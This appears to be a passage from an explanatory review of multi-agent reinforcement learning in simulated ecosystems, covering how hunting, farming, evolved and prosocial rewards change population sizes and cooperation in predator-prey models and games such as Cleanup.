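A species can therefore also gain by hunting less, an effect researchers call survival of the weakest. If A's hunting rate is half that of the others, A and B each have 40% of the total and C has 20%. In any finite population, chance eventually removes two of the three species. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2008) reports that the species with the lowest hunting rate is almost certain to be the survivor if the population is large.

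The outcome also depends on how a simulator fills the space left by a kill. *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations* (Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin, 2019) compares the version above with one in which a kill leaves an empty site that any species can breed into. In the second version, when all hunting and breeding rates are equal, each species fills a quarter of the sites and a quarter are empty. Doubling A's hunting rate reduces A to 1/7 of the sites, while B and C both rise to 2/7. A's share therefore falls in both versions, but its prey's share falls only in the first.

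On small grids, the weakest species can lose its advantage. Avelino and colleagues ran the version with empty sites 10,000 times for each grid size, with one species hunting at half the rate of the others. That species was the most likely to survive, but only on grids more than about 30 cells wide, or about 110 cells wide when the animals moved more. On smaller grids, large early swings in population often decided which species died out. On a grid 1,000 cells wide, where all three species persisted, cutting one species' hunting rate by less than about 40% left its prey slightly more numerous than the species itself. A small change in reward might therefore not produce the pattern the equations predict.

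### A species that learned to hunt less

In *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*, Honghao Yu and Robert Jack tested whether a learning algorithm would find this effect. Their simulated animals lived on a grid, where each kill left an empty site. Animals also died at random, and one that went too long without a kill bred at only 2% of the normal rate, so no species could last long without its prey.

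The algorithm set one hunting rate and one movement rate for all of species A. Its reward was the share of the grid that A occupied, or −1 if that share fell below 5%. It changed the rates in small steps, usually moving to the neighbouring setting with the best record so far. The hunting rates of species B and C stayed at 1.0.

When animals moved in random directions, the algorithm settled on a hunting rate for species A of 0.6 in a sparse world, where random deaths were frequent, and 0.2 in a crowded one. To isolate the effect of less hunting, Yu and Jack set A's rate to 0.5 in the sparse world and left movement unchanged. A then filled 20.5% of the grid instead of 17.1%, while its predator C fell from 17.1% to 11.8% and B rose slightly to 18.1%. The learned settings also included faster movement, so these figures don't give the exact gain from learning.

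Members of A lived longer but were hungrier. The share in the hungriest state rose from 74% to 77%, and these animals made up most of the population increase. An observer who judged the species by how well its members ate would have thought it was doing worse.

When A's hunting rate was zero, B multiplied, C became too rare to survive, and all three species died out. In versions of the model without hunger and random deaths, however, zero is usually the best rate for A.

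These results explain why a reward for kills could shrink a species that lives in such a circle. They don't show that individual agents would learn restraint, because the algorithm controlled the whole species and was rewarded for the size of the population. Agents that each learned from their own kills would probably hunt too much, for the same reason that the sheep overgrazed.

### Agents that learned to weed

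Agents that learn separately can sometimes exploit an indirect effect if enough of the benefit returns to them. Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, placed four agents on a 30-by-30 grid with three kinds of plants. A wild plant appeared at random and was worth 1 point, and a weed was worth nothing. A fully grown crop was worth 0.5 points, or up to 10.5 by the paper's formula if its cell stayed wet for all 20 steps of summer. Every harvest carried a small penalty, so an agent that pulled up a weed lost reward.

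The weed harmed the agents only by suppressing the crop. At the start of each summer, a cell's score for growing a crop was proportional to

crop seeds / (1 + β × weed seeds)

where β sets how strongly weed seeds suppress the crop. If β were 0.5, for example, four weed seeds would cut the score to a third. Weeds spread their seeds in the last ten steps of summer, before winter killed every plant. Pulling up a weed in early summer could therefore help the crop in the following year.

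Each agent had its own neural network and learned only from its own reward. It saw the 11 by 11 grid of cells around it and could carry water and seeds. An episode lasted 1,024 steps, or about 25 years of summer and winter, and training lasted a million episodes.

The agents lived on wild plants at first, but by about halfway through training they had become farmers. They moved much less, ate few wild plants, pulled up weeds in summer, and spread water and crop seeds in winter. Weeds became scarcer around the crops, and the crops multiplied. It is unclear how much of the increase came from weeding, because watered crops also spread more seeds.

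Farming required a high discount factor (0.999 in the successful example) because its drawbacks are immediate, while its benefits build up over many years. A reward 400 steps away, or ten simulated years, keeps 67% of its value with a discount factor of 0.999 but only 2% with a factor of 0.99. Agents with lower discount factors kept searching for wild plants even when these were rare.

The agents also learned to farm only when wild food was scarce, although farming could have earned them more even when it was plentiful. Hamon and colleagues suggest that agents with plenty of wild food kept gathering because it was already rewarding enough that most small steps towards farming, such as pulling up a few weeds, would have lowered their reward.

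The experiment kept the rewards for the three plants constant, so it doesn't measure the effect of changing a reward. It does show that rewarding agents for eating one plant can lead them to reduce another that they never eat for reward. A designer who checked the list of rewards only for the weed would have found no sign of this effect.

### Cheaters and lock-in

Farming did not emerge in groups of more than about five agents. Hamon and colleagues attribute this to cheaters, which eat the crops without watering or weeding. Any agent can harvest any crop, so a farmer's share of what it grows shrinks as the group gets larger. The same was true of a sheep's share of the grass it left uneaten.

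The evidence for cheating is indirect, however. By the end, even the agent that watered the most in the larger groups watered very little, so there were hardly any farmers to cheat. Farmers may have given up because others took their crops, or the larger groups, on a grid of the same size, may have eaten the crops before any agent could learn to grow them. When agents kept their positions from one episode to the next, instead of starting in random places, farming emerged in groups of up to about ten. This fits the cheating explanation if staying in place made it easier for farmers to harvest their own plots, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

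The researchers then let rewards determine births and deaths. An agent produced a copy of itself with the same policy when its total reward passed an upper threshold, and died when the total fell below a lower one. The population grew to the maximum of 32 where farming emerged and stayed at about 15 where it did not. Hamon and colleagues treat the copying as a simple form of social learning and call it a "firewall" against cheaters, since successful farmers passed on their behaviour.

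Cheaters could copy themselves by the same rule, so copying alone does not obviously favour farmers. A farmer's copies already knew how to farm, which may have helped because a growing group did not have to discover farming again. Comparing this with a group of trained farmers that gained the same number of new members without selection would help to separate these explanations.

In another experiment, Hamon and colleagues gradually reduced wild food during training and then restored it. The agents switched to farming when wild food became scarce, and kept farming after it returned to its earlier level. In a simpler model without learning, farming and gathering were both stable over a range of conditions. Farmers in that model went back to gathering only when wild plants grew much faster than they had at the original switch.

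Hamon and colleagues conclude that farming is effectively irreversible once established. In the learning simulation, though, the agents may have had no reason to go back to gathering. The researchers report that agents could earn more by farming than by gathering even when wild food was plentiful, so scarcity may have pushed them to find a better strategy they had missed. Returning wild food to its original level would then not bring back the weeds, because the agents' policies had changed.

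## When the other agents learn and evolve in response

Most of the calculations so far changed the behaviour of one species and kept the others' behaviour fixed. The goats did not learn to graze better after the sheep did, and the prey did not learn to evade predators that had become better hunters. In a simulation where every species learns, a new reward for one species changes what works best for the others, and their responses can enlarge, cancel or reverse the reward's effect on the populations.

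### Frozen and adaptive effects

The effect of a new reward on population sizes has two parts. The frozen effect is the change when the species with the new reward learns and every other species keeps its old policy. The adaptive effect is the further change when the others relearn too.

In an example from the previous section, 8 wolves hunted 20 sheep and 20 goats, and a new reward raised the wolves' attack rate on both prey from 0.1 to 0.125. Suppose the prey can learn to evade wolves well enough to bring the attack rate on them back to 0.1, without grazing any less. The equations then give these populations:

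| Species | Before the new reward | Prey frozen | Only sheep relearn | Sheep and goats relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 20 | 16 | 28 | 20 |
| Goats | 20 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Wolves | 8 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 8 |

If only the sheep relearn, the frozen effect removes four sheep but the adaptive effect adds 12, so there are eight more sheep than before the wolves improved. The goat population falls by four and then by six more, because the additional sheep feed wolves that still catch goats easily. If both prey species relearn, the new reward has no lasting effect on any population.

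An agent's behaviour can change even when its policy is frozen. For example, a goat that sees less grass may walk further under the same policy, and this change counts as part of the frozen effect.

### Why each learner faces a changing world

When wolves learn, a sheep's estimates of what its actions are worth can become wrong. Suppose a sheep used to gain 1 point by visiting a thicket, but wolves have learned to wait there and it now loses 1 point per visit on average. If each visit moves the sheep's estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result, the estimate after n visits is on average −1 + 2 × 0.9ⁿ, which turns negative on the seventh visit. Once the sheep stop coming, the wolves' estimate of the thicket is also out of date.

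One remedy is to train the species in turns. Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Co-Evolution of Predator-Prey Ecosystems by Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained prey to respond as well as possible to predators with a fixed policy, and trained predators against fixed prey. This gives each species a stable problem to learn, but only until the next turn. Training in turns did not prevent the overhunting in Lopez Ruiz's simulations.

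### The freeze-then-release test

An experimenter could measure both effects by training all the species under the old rewards until their populations settle, then giving one species, say the sheep, a new reward. At first, only the sheep keep learning. Once the populations settle again, the experimenter lets the other species learn too.

This sequence fails if the goats die out during the frozen stage, because no goats remain to relearn. Running four copies of the original simulation would avoid this. Two copies keep the sheep's old reward and two use the new one. In one copy of each pair, only the sheep continue to learn, and in the other, every species does. The frozen effect is the difference in results between the two copies where only the sheep learn. The total effect is the difference between the two copies where every species learns, and subtracting the frozen effect from it leaves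 the adaptive effect.

The copies with the old reward are necessary because further training can change populations even when no reward changes, as it did in Lopez Ruiz's simulations. The experimenter would also need to repeat the whole procedure with separately trained animals.

No published simulation of an ecosystem appears to have run the full test, but several have compared populations with learning switched on and off.

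### Predators that had to keep learning

In an early example, *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Yang, Yu and colleagues placed 10,000 predators and 5,000 prey on a grid of a million cells. Only the predators learned. They shared one network, but it also took each predator's identity code as an input, so two predators could act differently in the same situation. A predator lost a hundredth of its full health at each step and starved unless it ate. Catching prey could require a group, which shared the food equally.

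The researchers trained the predators while prey bred at a rate of 0.006 per step, then raised the rate to 0.01. When the predators continued to learn, both populations kept cycling after a period of adjustment. With learning switched off, the prey multiplied exponentially and the predators died out.

Yang and colleagues explain that the predators' old policy no longer suited what they saw. As prey filled the map, the predators could barely gather into groups large enough to hunt, and they starved while surrounded by food. The Lotka-Volterra equations predict instead that a higher birth rate among prey will increase the number of predators, but they assume a constant attack rate. The attack rate of a frozen policy can be very different in a crowded world.

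Yang and colleagues also fitted those equations to the runs with learning. At equilibrium, the fitted equations give about 1,640 prey and 17,900 predators with the lower birth rate, and about 1,270 prey and 24,100 predators with the higher one. Changing only the prey's growth rate in the first fit would give 22,900 predators and leave the prey at 1,640. The remaining difference might come from learning, but the paper gives the predators' death rates only as 0.001 and 0.0012, which aren't precise enough to be sure.

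The comparison also lacks a control in which predators with frozen policies face the original birth rate, so switching off learning, rather than the extra prey, could have caused the collapse. The researchers also changed the birth rate rather than a reward, and the prey never learned. The experiment therefore shows only that relearning can determine whether a species survives a change, and provides little evidence about how two learning species respond to each other.

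### Does it matter which species learns?

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* concludes that learning by predators tends to stabilise ecosystems, while learning by prey often causes oscillations and sometimes collapse. The four studies it cites only partly support this conclusion.

The most detailed figures come from Wang, Cheng and Wang (2019), in *Deep-Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Evolution in a Predator–Prey System*. Their predators and prey lived on a grid of 10,000 cells for 20,000 steps. Predators starved after about ten steps without food. The averages below come from single runs:

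| Which species learned | Predators | Prey | Did predators die out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 881 | 1,655 | No |
| Predators only | 934 | 1,849 | No |
| Prey only | 813 | 1,760 | No |
| Both | 730 | 1,732 | No |
| Both, prey starting 500 steps later | 825 | 1,944 | No |
| Both, predators starting 500 steps later | 565 | 3,617 | Yes |
| Both, prey training half as often | 532 | 3,790 | Yes |
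| Both, predators training half as often | 819 | 1,922 | No |

Predators did best when only they learned. They died out only when both species learned but on different schedules. During learning, the prey population oscillated less when the prey learned than when the predators did. The strong oscillations appeared in a separate test, in which the researchers suddenly gave the trained policy to prey that had been moving at random.

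Wang and colleagues attribute the extinctions to one species falling behind or finishing its learning too early. But a 500-step delay is a doubtful cause, because the paper shows the late-starting predators still hunting in groups after more than 13,500 steps. Each schedule had only one run, so chance could explain the difference.

The reward may also explain why learning predators did so little harm. At each step, they earned 20 points for every prey animal next to them and fewer points for prey further away, but nothing for eating, so eating a prey animal could lower a predator's next reward. A similar shaping reward taught an earlier predator to trail its prey. The larger populations of both species may therefore be due to this particular reward rather than to learning by predators in general.

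A follow-up, *A reinforcement learning-based predator-prey model* (Wang, Zheng and Wang, 2020), also found that learning by predators was stabilising and that learning by prey caused oscillations and put predators at risk. But it found the most predators when both species learned, which was the case with the fewest predators in the earlier study's four basic comparisons.

In each of three runs with different random seeds, both populations were larger and steadier when both species had trained than when all the animals moved at random. The populations were less stable when Park and colleagues used the type of training algorithm from the 2019 study. Park and colleagues never trained one species alone, so we can't tell from their results which species' learning matters more.

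The fourth study, *Co-evolution in predator prey through reinforcement learning* (Olsen and Fraczkowski, 2015), bears most directly on rewards. In it, learning made both species more successful. Varying the reward function had no significant effect when both species learned, but could affect the results when only one did. This is consistent with the idea that each species' response tends to cancel the effect of the other's reward, as in the last column of the wolves' table. But a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the effects cancelled, because the different rewards may have taught similar behaviour.

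Together, the four studies suggest that the effect of a reward depends on which other species are learning. They don't support a general rule that learning by predators stabilises an ecosystem and learning by prey disrupts it.

### Species that share a table of experience

Jiang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors simulation gives clearer evidence about extinction because they ran each setting 1,000 times. All members of a species shared one table of estimated returns. The table had 15 rows, one for each possible combination of prey and predator numbers on the four neighbouring sites, and seven columns, one for each movement speed, from about 1/400 of a baseline rate to 400 times that rate.

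Without learning, every animal moved at the baseline rate, and the three species formed spiral waves that followed one another across the grid. Faster movement made the waves larger, and once they were nearly as large as the grid, one species usually disappeared. On the paper's scale of mobility, extinction became common above about 0.00045 and almost certain above 0.001. With learned movement, at least one species died out in fewer than 10% of runs at every mobility tested.

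Animals following the learned tables moved quickly when predators were near and stayed almost still when they had prey beside them. Neighbours in different situations therefore moved at very different speeds, which broke up the waves.

Jiang and colleagues then changed the rewards for all three species at once. Raising the reward for a kill from 2 points to 40 made animals stay near prey even when they should have fled, so they gathered in clusters and the population cycles returned. Rewarding survival with 40 points and a kill with only 1 made nearly all of them move fast, much as in a fixed-speed world with high mobility. Both changes made extinction more likely. This is one of the few direct demonstrations that changing individual rewards, without changing the physics, can determine whether species coexist.

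In another test, only species A used a learned table, while B and C moved at the baseline rate. Mobility was low enough that species with fixed movement would normally coexist. A became far more numerous than the others, but at least one species died out in 15% or 19% of runs (the paper gives both figures). In one such run, A's advantage caused B to die out first. B had hunted C, so C then multiplied and ate all of A.

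These experiments measure the effects of rewards only when no species can adapt to the others. Each species built its table while all the animals moved at random, and the tables stayed fixed once the test began. So when two species with new rewards harmed A in the experiment described earlier, A couldn't learn a response. Relearning might have saved A, or it might have produced new cycles.

### Rewards that mutate

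Evolution adds a slower kind of response, because offspring can inherit rewards that differ from those of their parents' competitors. Kanagawa and Doya (2026), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, simulated prey and predators whose rewards no designer had chosen. Each animal's reward at each step was

w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × effort + 0.1 × w₃ × closeness of prey + 0.1 × w₄ × closeness of a predator

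The four weights started near zero and passed from parent to offspring with random mutations. A prey animal with w₄ at −20 loses 1 point per step when its closeness sensor reads 0.5, so it learns to avoid predators. Kanagawa and Doya call this fear. A positive w₃ gives prey a social reward for being near one another.

Each newborn started with its own untrained network rather than an inherited policy, and learned during its life with a discount factor of 0.999. Energy determined births and affected the chance of death, so selection favoured reward weights that led animals to learn to survive and breed. A weight that increased an animal's reward without helping it breed would have no such advantage. Malthusian reinforcement learning instead uses the reward itself to determine where a species grows.

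The animals lived in a walled square where one food item appeared every two steps. Prey ate the food, and predators gained 60% of the energy stored in the prey they caught. Each run began with 150 prey and 10 predators, with limits of 450 and 50, and lasted 10.24 million steps. Each setting had five runs with different random seeds. In the standard setting, prey went through about 500 generations and predators about 50, so the prey's rewards had far more opportunities to evolve.

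Both species evolved to find eating rewarding. Fear of predators was common in prey, but in two of the five runs most prey evolved a positive reward for seeing predators and a strong social reward. In those two runs, the predators' reward for seeing prey stayed near zero. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that predators had less need to seek out prey that approached them, which would mean that one species' evolved rewards had changed the other's. This explanation is plausible, but five runs are too few to establish it.

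### Grouping and fleeing

In one run, the prey split into two lineages after about 5 million steps. Members of one lineage mostly had a positive weight for predators and stayed in larger groups. Members of the other feared predators, spent more time alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The fleeing lineage was smaller at first but overtook the grouping one between 8 and 9 million steps. The other four runs also contained prey with positive and negative weights for predators.

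Kanagawa and Doya interpret the lineages as two defensive strategies, with some prey relying on the group and others on escape. Their measurements support the claim that the lineages behaved differently, but not the claim that groups protected their members, because the paper does not compare how often predators killed animals from each lineage. The paper does show that quite different rewards can persist together within one species for millions of steps.

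Next, the researchers varied the size of the predators' mouths, with larger mouths making prey easier to catch. From the smallest mouth to the largest, the average number of prey fell from 398 to 331, or 17%, while the number of predators fell only from 23.5 to 22.2. Larger mouths also led to more fear and a stronger social reward in prey.

The evolution of fear may have kept the predators from benefiting from their larger mouths, but the experiment can't confirm this because it has no version in which the prey's rewards stay fixed. Better hunting can also reduce a predator's numbers without any response from the prey, as happened in the overexploitation model. The averages leave out one run in which large-mouthed predators died out, and the limit of 450 may have held down prey numbers in the setting with the weakest predators.

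The run excluded from the averages shows selection acting on rewards. Just before the prey population collapsed, the predators had high reward weights for eating and for seeing prey. During the collapse, the prey's average weight for seeing predators suddenly dropped, probably because the predators ate the least fearful prey. The predators died out soon after 2 million steps.

In most of the surviving runs where predators had large mouths, they evolved a negative reward weight for eating. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that this kept hunting sustainable. But a greedier predator should leave more offspring than its neighbours, for the same reason that selection favoured the sheep that overgrazed. With only about 22 predators alive at a time, the weights could also have drifted by chance, especially if large mouths let predators catch enough prey without being rewarded for it.

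As the food supply rose from 0.4 to 0.6 items per step, the average number of prey fell from 375 to 342 and the average number of predators rose from 18.5 to 25.4. Fewer prey evolved fear in the richest setting, despite the additional predators. These averages again cover only the runs in which the populations survived. Extinctions were so frequent in the richest setting that the researchers used only 5 of 13 runs.

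### Does selection undo a designer's shaping?

If offspring inherit rewards with mutations, a designer's reward is only a starting point. Whether it lasts depends on how it affects individual fitness. The bold sheep in an earlier section earned more reward than cautious sheep but had half their fitness. Suppose a designer's shaping has made the whole flock bold, and a mutation then makes one sheep in 100 cautious. The ratio of cautious to bold sheep doubles each generation, so cautious sheep are the majority after seven generations.

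Selection would not undo every kind of shaping that harms the population. A reward for better grazing would still spread among the sheep that overgrazed, even as it shrank the flock. A reward for restraint could disappear even if it benefited the whole species, as in survival of the weakest. Rewards that lead to the same behaviour, such as a reward and a copy of it with every weight doubled, may drift.

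Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an animal on contact. In all five surviving runs, the animals evolved a positive reward for seeing pitfalls. Food had accumulated around the pitfalls, and animals that fed well could survive several falls. Many died there, but approaching the pitfalls seems to have helped enough of them to breed. If a designer had penalised going near the pitfalls, selection would probably have worked against that penalty.

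Still, the weights in these simulations started near zero, so the experiment shows which rewards evolve without a designer but doesn't test what happens to a reward that a designer sets. To test that, an experimenter could give every prey animal the same strong starting weight, such as a penalty for approaching pitfalls, and run simulations with and without mutation. If selection undoes the designer's reward, the weight should return towards the values that evolved from zero, and the population should move away from its level in the runs without mutation. The split between grouping and fleeing prey suggests that separate runs might not all return to the same reward.

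## Rewards for cooperation and what they do to the group

Each sheep that overgrazed the meadow learned only from its own food, so its reward did not include the loss of grass to the others. A designer can include that loss in the reward. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this, mostly in games with a fixed number of agents, and the group usually earns more. Whether this would make a population grow depends on which agents get the food.

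### Rewards that depend on other agents

A prosocial reward adds a share of what the other agents receive:

Pᵢ = rᵢ + w × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward. An agent with a weight w of 0 is selfish, and one with a weight of 1 is fully prosocial, meaning it learns to maximise the group's total reward. The agent, or the program that trains it, has to observe every agent's reward.

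Inequity aversion penalises differences between agents instead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model from economics in which the reward is

Iᵢ = rᵢ − α × (how far others are ahead of i, on average) − β × (how far i is ahead of others, on average)

The α term works like envy and the β term like guilt. This reward also requires observing what other agents receive. Because agents eat at different times, the program compares running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, rather than single-step rewards.

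A difference reward pays an agent for its contribution to the group:

Dᵢ = G(all agents) − G(all agents without i)

G is a score for the whole group, such as the total amount of food eaten. Agent i's reward, Dᵢ, is G minus the score the group would have had without agent i. Wolpert and Tumer, in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), call this kind of reward the "wonderful life utility" because it compares the world with one in which the agent had never existed. Agent i's actions don't affect the score being subtracted, so an action raises Dᵢ exactly when it raises G.

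The subtraction makes learning easier. Suppose 100 sheep graze separate plots, and each one's food varies randomly by about 1 unit a day. The total for the other 99 then varies by about 10 units, so a sheep rewarded with the flock's total would have trouble noticing that a better route had earned it 1 unit more. Its difference reward leaves out the random variation from the other plots. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in teams that share one reward, where agents can't tell from the reward whose action produced it.

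Calculating what the group would have earned without the agent is difficult. In an ecosystem, removing one sheep changes the grass, the wolves and later births. The program might have to run a second simulation for every sheep, and chance events would soon make the two runs differ for reasons unrelated to the sheep's removal.

### Three agents on one pasture

Suppose three agents share a pasture, and each chooses how much effort to put into grazing. Each unit of effort yields 12 units of food minus the total effort. If two selfish agents put in 3 units each, the third eats x(6 − x) for an effort of x, which is highest when x is also 3. All three therefore choose 3. Each unit then yields 3 units of food, so each agent eats 9 and the group eats 27.

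The total is largest, at 36, when their efforts add up to 6. Three fully prosocial agents can achieve this by choosing 2 each, which gives each of them 12 units of food. The results are very different if only some of the agents are prosocial:

| Fully prosocial agents | Effort of each prosocial agent | Effort of each selfish agent | Food per prosocial agent | Food per selfish agent | Total food |
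|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3 | – | 9 | 27 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 2, if they split the work equally | – | 12 | – | 36 |

A lone prosocial agent stops grazing because the other two already put in 8 units of effort, and any more would reduce the total eaten. Stopping raises that total from 27 to 32 units, but the prosocial agent eats nothing. A partly prosocial agent also does badly among selfish ones. With a weight of 0.25, it eats 5.9 units while each of the others eats 11.8, and with a weight of 0.5 or more, it stops grazing.

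Three fully prosocial agents have no reason to share equally. If one grazes with 6 units of effort and the others do nothing, the total is still 36, and none of them can raise it. A weight slightly below 1 solves this problem in the pasture, because each agent then values its own food a little more than the others'. With a weight of 0.9, the only equilibrium is an effort of about 2.07 each, and the total is 35.96.

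The difference reward leads to the same equilibria as full prosociality, including the unequal ones. When all three agents choose 2, each agent's difference reward is 36 − 32 = 4, because it eats 12 units but reduces the others' total by 8. A lone agent with this reward among selfish ones would also stop grazing.

Inequity aversion keeps the shares equal but can leave the total high or low. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, any equal effort from 2.4 to about 3.4 is an equilibrium. The total is 34.6 at the lower end and 17.6 at the upper end, well below what selfish agents get. At the upper end, an agent would eat more by grazing a little less, but the penalty for having less than the others would outweigh the extra food.

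### When births follow food

The lone prosocial agent would starve in an ecosystem. If a selfish agent's offspring took its place, the total would fall back to 27, erasing the gain from the prosocial agent's restraint.

Suppose an agent needs 9 units of food to survive and replace itself. The pasture then supports three selfish agents or four fully prosocial ones that share equally. But if one of the four has a selfish offspring that takes its place, the offspring learns to graze with 6 units of effort, and the other three stop grazing. The selfish agent eats all 36 units of food and multiplies, and the prosocial agents die out, leaving three selfish agents that eat 9 units each.

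Even if the prosocial agents' policies were frozen and each agent kept grazing with 1.5 units of effort, the selfish agent would eat 14.1 units and each prosocial agent only 5.6.

In many simulators, all members of a species have the same reward, so selfish agents are more likely to belong to another species. In the earlier model of overgrazing, a prosocial reward that lowered the sheep's attack rate from 0.05 to 0.02 would increase a flock living alone from 16 to 25. If the meadow also had goats grazing at 0.05, the goats would keep the grass at 20 units. The sheep, which would now need 50 to maintain their numbers, would halve about every 12 units of time. A reward that helps a species living alone can therefore cause a competitor to displace it.

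### One prosocial partner in a hunt

A single prosocial agent can do well when its partner also gains by cooperating. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game in which two players each either hunt a stag or forage. If both hunt, each gets 2 points. A player who forages gets 1 point whatever the other does. A player who hunts alone gets less than 1 point, and the researchers varied how much less.

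Suppose that two players earn 2 points each if they hunt together, while a player that hunts alone loses 2 and a player that doesn't hunt earns 1. A selfish player should then hunt only if it thinks its partner is at least 75% likely to join in. A fully prosocial player also counts its partner's loss if the partner hunts alone, which lowers the threshold to 37.5%. A selfish partner that keeps meeting a hunter learns to hunt too, and both end up with 2 points instead of 1.

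In Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations of this game, making one player prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. With five players, making one prosocial greatly improved the chance that everyone would hunt if the other four interacted only with that player, but had little effect if all five interacted with one another.

In another five-player game, each player chose an effort from 0 to 5, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest effort chosen. Coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. One likely reason is that a player who works harder raises the lowest effort only if that player alone had chosen it, so the extra effort is usually wasted.

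Hunting could also be too hard to learn for one prosocial agent to make much difference. This happened in a version on a 5 by 5 grid, where the stag chased the nearer agent. That agent often ran into the stag before its partner arrived, and learned to avoid it. One prosocial agent did help in another game, where two agents had to wait for plants to ripen.

These results don't apply to the pasture, where a selfish agent gains by grazing more when its partner grazes less. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in a social dilemma, and that selfishness is better if the partner can't adapt.

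### Clean water and apples

Much of the later work uses a game called Cleanup, in which five agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect from an orchard. Pollution builds up in a river, which slows the growth of the apples and, above a certain level, stops it. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing for this and have to leave the orchard to do it, so each agent earns more if the others clean while it collects apples. An agent can also fire a beam, which deducts 1 point from its own score and 50 from the score of the agent it hits.

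Hughes and colleagues introduced Cleanup to test inequity aversion. In groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a large total reward. Guilt worked without any punishment, but only if enough agents had it. Envy worked even when few agents had it, because the envious agents punished those that took more than their share. Guilt was especially effective in games like Cleanup, and envy in games like Harvest, where agents run out of apples if they pick too many.

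Timing seems to explain much of the effect. An agent that stops cleaning loses apples only later, but a "guilt" penalty lowers its reward as soon as it gets ahead of the others. When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) tested the prosocial reward in both games with weights from 0 to 2. A weight of 0.85 worked best and raised the group's total score, but the agents' shares of it were very unequal. In Cleanup, the researchers found no solution in which the group scored more than 20 points in total and every agent scored above zero.

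In the pasture, a weight below 1 was enough to make agents share equally, but the pasture has only one kind of work. Suppose that an agent in Cleanup can either eat one apple or clean long enough for the others to get two more. With a weight of 0.85, cleaning earns it 1.7 points and eating earns 1, so it does best to clean and never eat. If agents needed apples to survive, the cleaners would starve and the river would become polluted again.

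The group's total reward can be misleading in Harvest too. Jaques and colleagues found that it could become very high when one agent failed to learn to collect apples, because one fewer agent was depleting them. The researchers discarded such runs. In an ecosystem, that agent would have starved, so the same high total would mean a smaller population.

One method rewards an agent for influencing what others do. The program estimates how another agent's action would have differed if the first agent had acted differently, and gives a larger reward for a larger difference. It needs to observe the other agents' actions but not their rewards. Groups trained with this reward scored higher in both test games than groups of ordinary learners. The researchers point out that an agent could also influence others in harmful ways, so the reward does not guarantee cooperation.

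### Altruists that go hungry

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target angle for how rewards should be divided. An agent with a target of 0° preferred to earn all the reward itself, one with 45° preferred to earn as much as the others did on average, and one with 90° preferred that the others earn all of it. Agents still earned points for apples, but lost reward when the actual division differed from their target.

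The researchers trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and HarvestPatch in groups of five. HarvestPatch is a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies when an agent takes its last apple. Equality runs from 0, when one agent earns everything, to 1, when all earn the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
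|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the all-altruist populations earned the most reward but shared it least equally. A population of 30 would score about 0.29 for equality if nine agents split all the reward evenly and the other 21 got nothing. McKee and colleagues explain that most of the altruists served the group while a few specialised in collecting the apples.

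Rewarding equality alone can leave a whole population poor. In Cleanup, the populations at 45° earned almost no reward. Multiplying everyone's reward by ten doesn't change the angle, so an agent with this target loses nothing when all are equally poor.

McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations learn better all-round policies, but diversity may not be the main reason. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations differed from the altruists in average target as well as diversity. At an average target of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the mixed populations earned 764 in HarvestPatch and the uniform ones 666, a small difference given how much the populations varied. Among the mixed populations, more diversity helped slightly in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but had no clear effect in Cleanup.

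The researchers also studied one mixed population in each game. Agents with higher targets spared the last apple in a patch more often and cleaned more of the river, but they tended to earn less than the others. If births depended on apples and offspring inherited their parents' targets, selection would probably remove the agents that kept the apples growing.

### Combining altruism with fairness

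One response is to reward agents for both a high total and equal shares. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined them in a single formula for two agents:

U = (αR₁^ρ + (1 − α)R₂^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R₁ is the agent's own return and R₂ is the other agent's. A lower α makes the agent more altruistic, and a lower ρ gives more weight to equality. If α is 0.5 and ρ is 1, returns of 10 and 10 are worth 10, and so are returns of 20 and 0. If ρ drops to 0.2, the equal returns are still worth 10, but the unequal ones are worth only 0.6.

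Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which half of all attempts to clean failed:

| Reward | Total reward per step | Trials in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 0.31 | 9 of 10 |
| Average reward of the pair | 0.18 | 0 of 10 |
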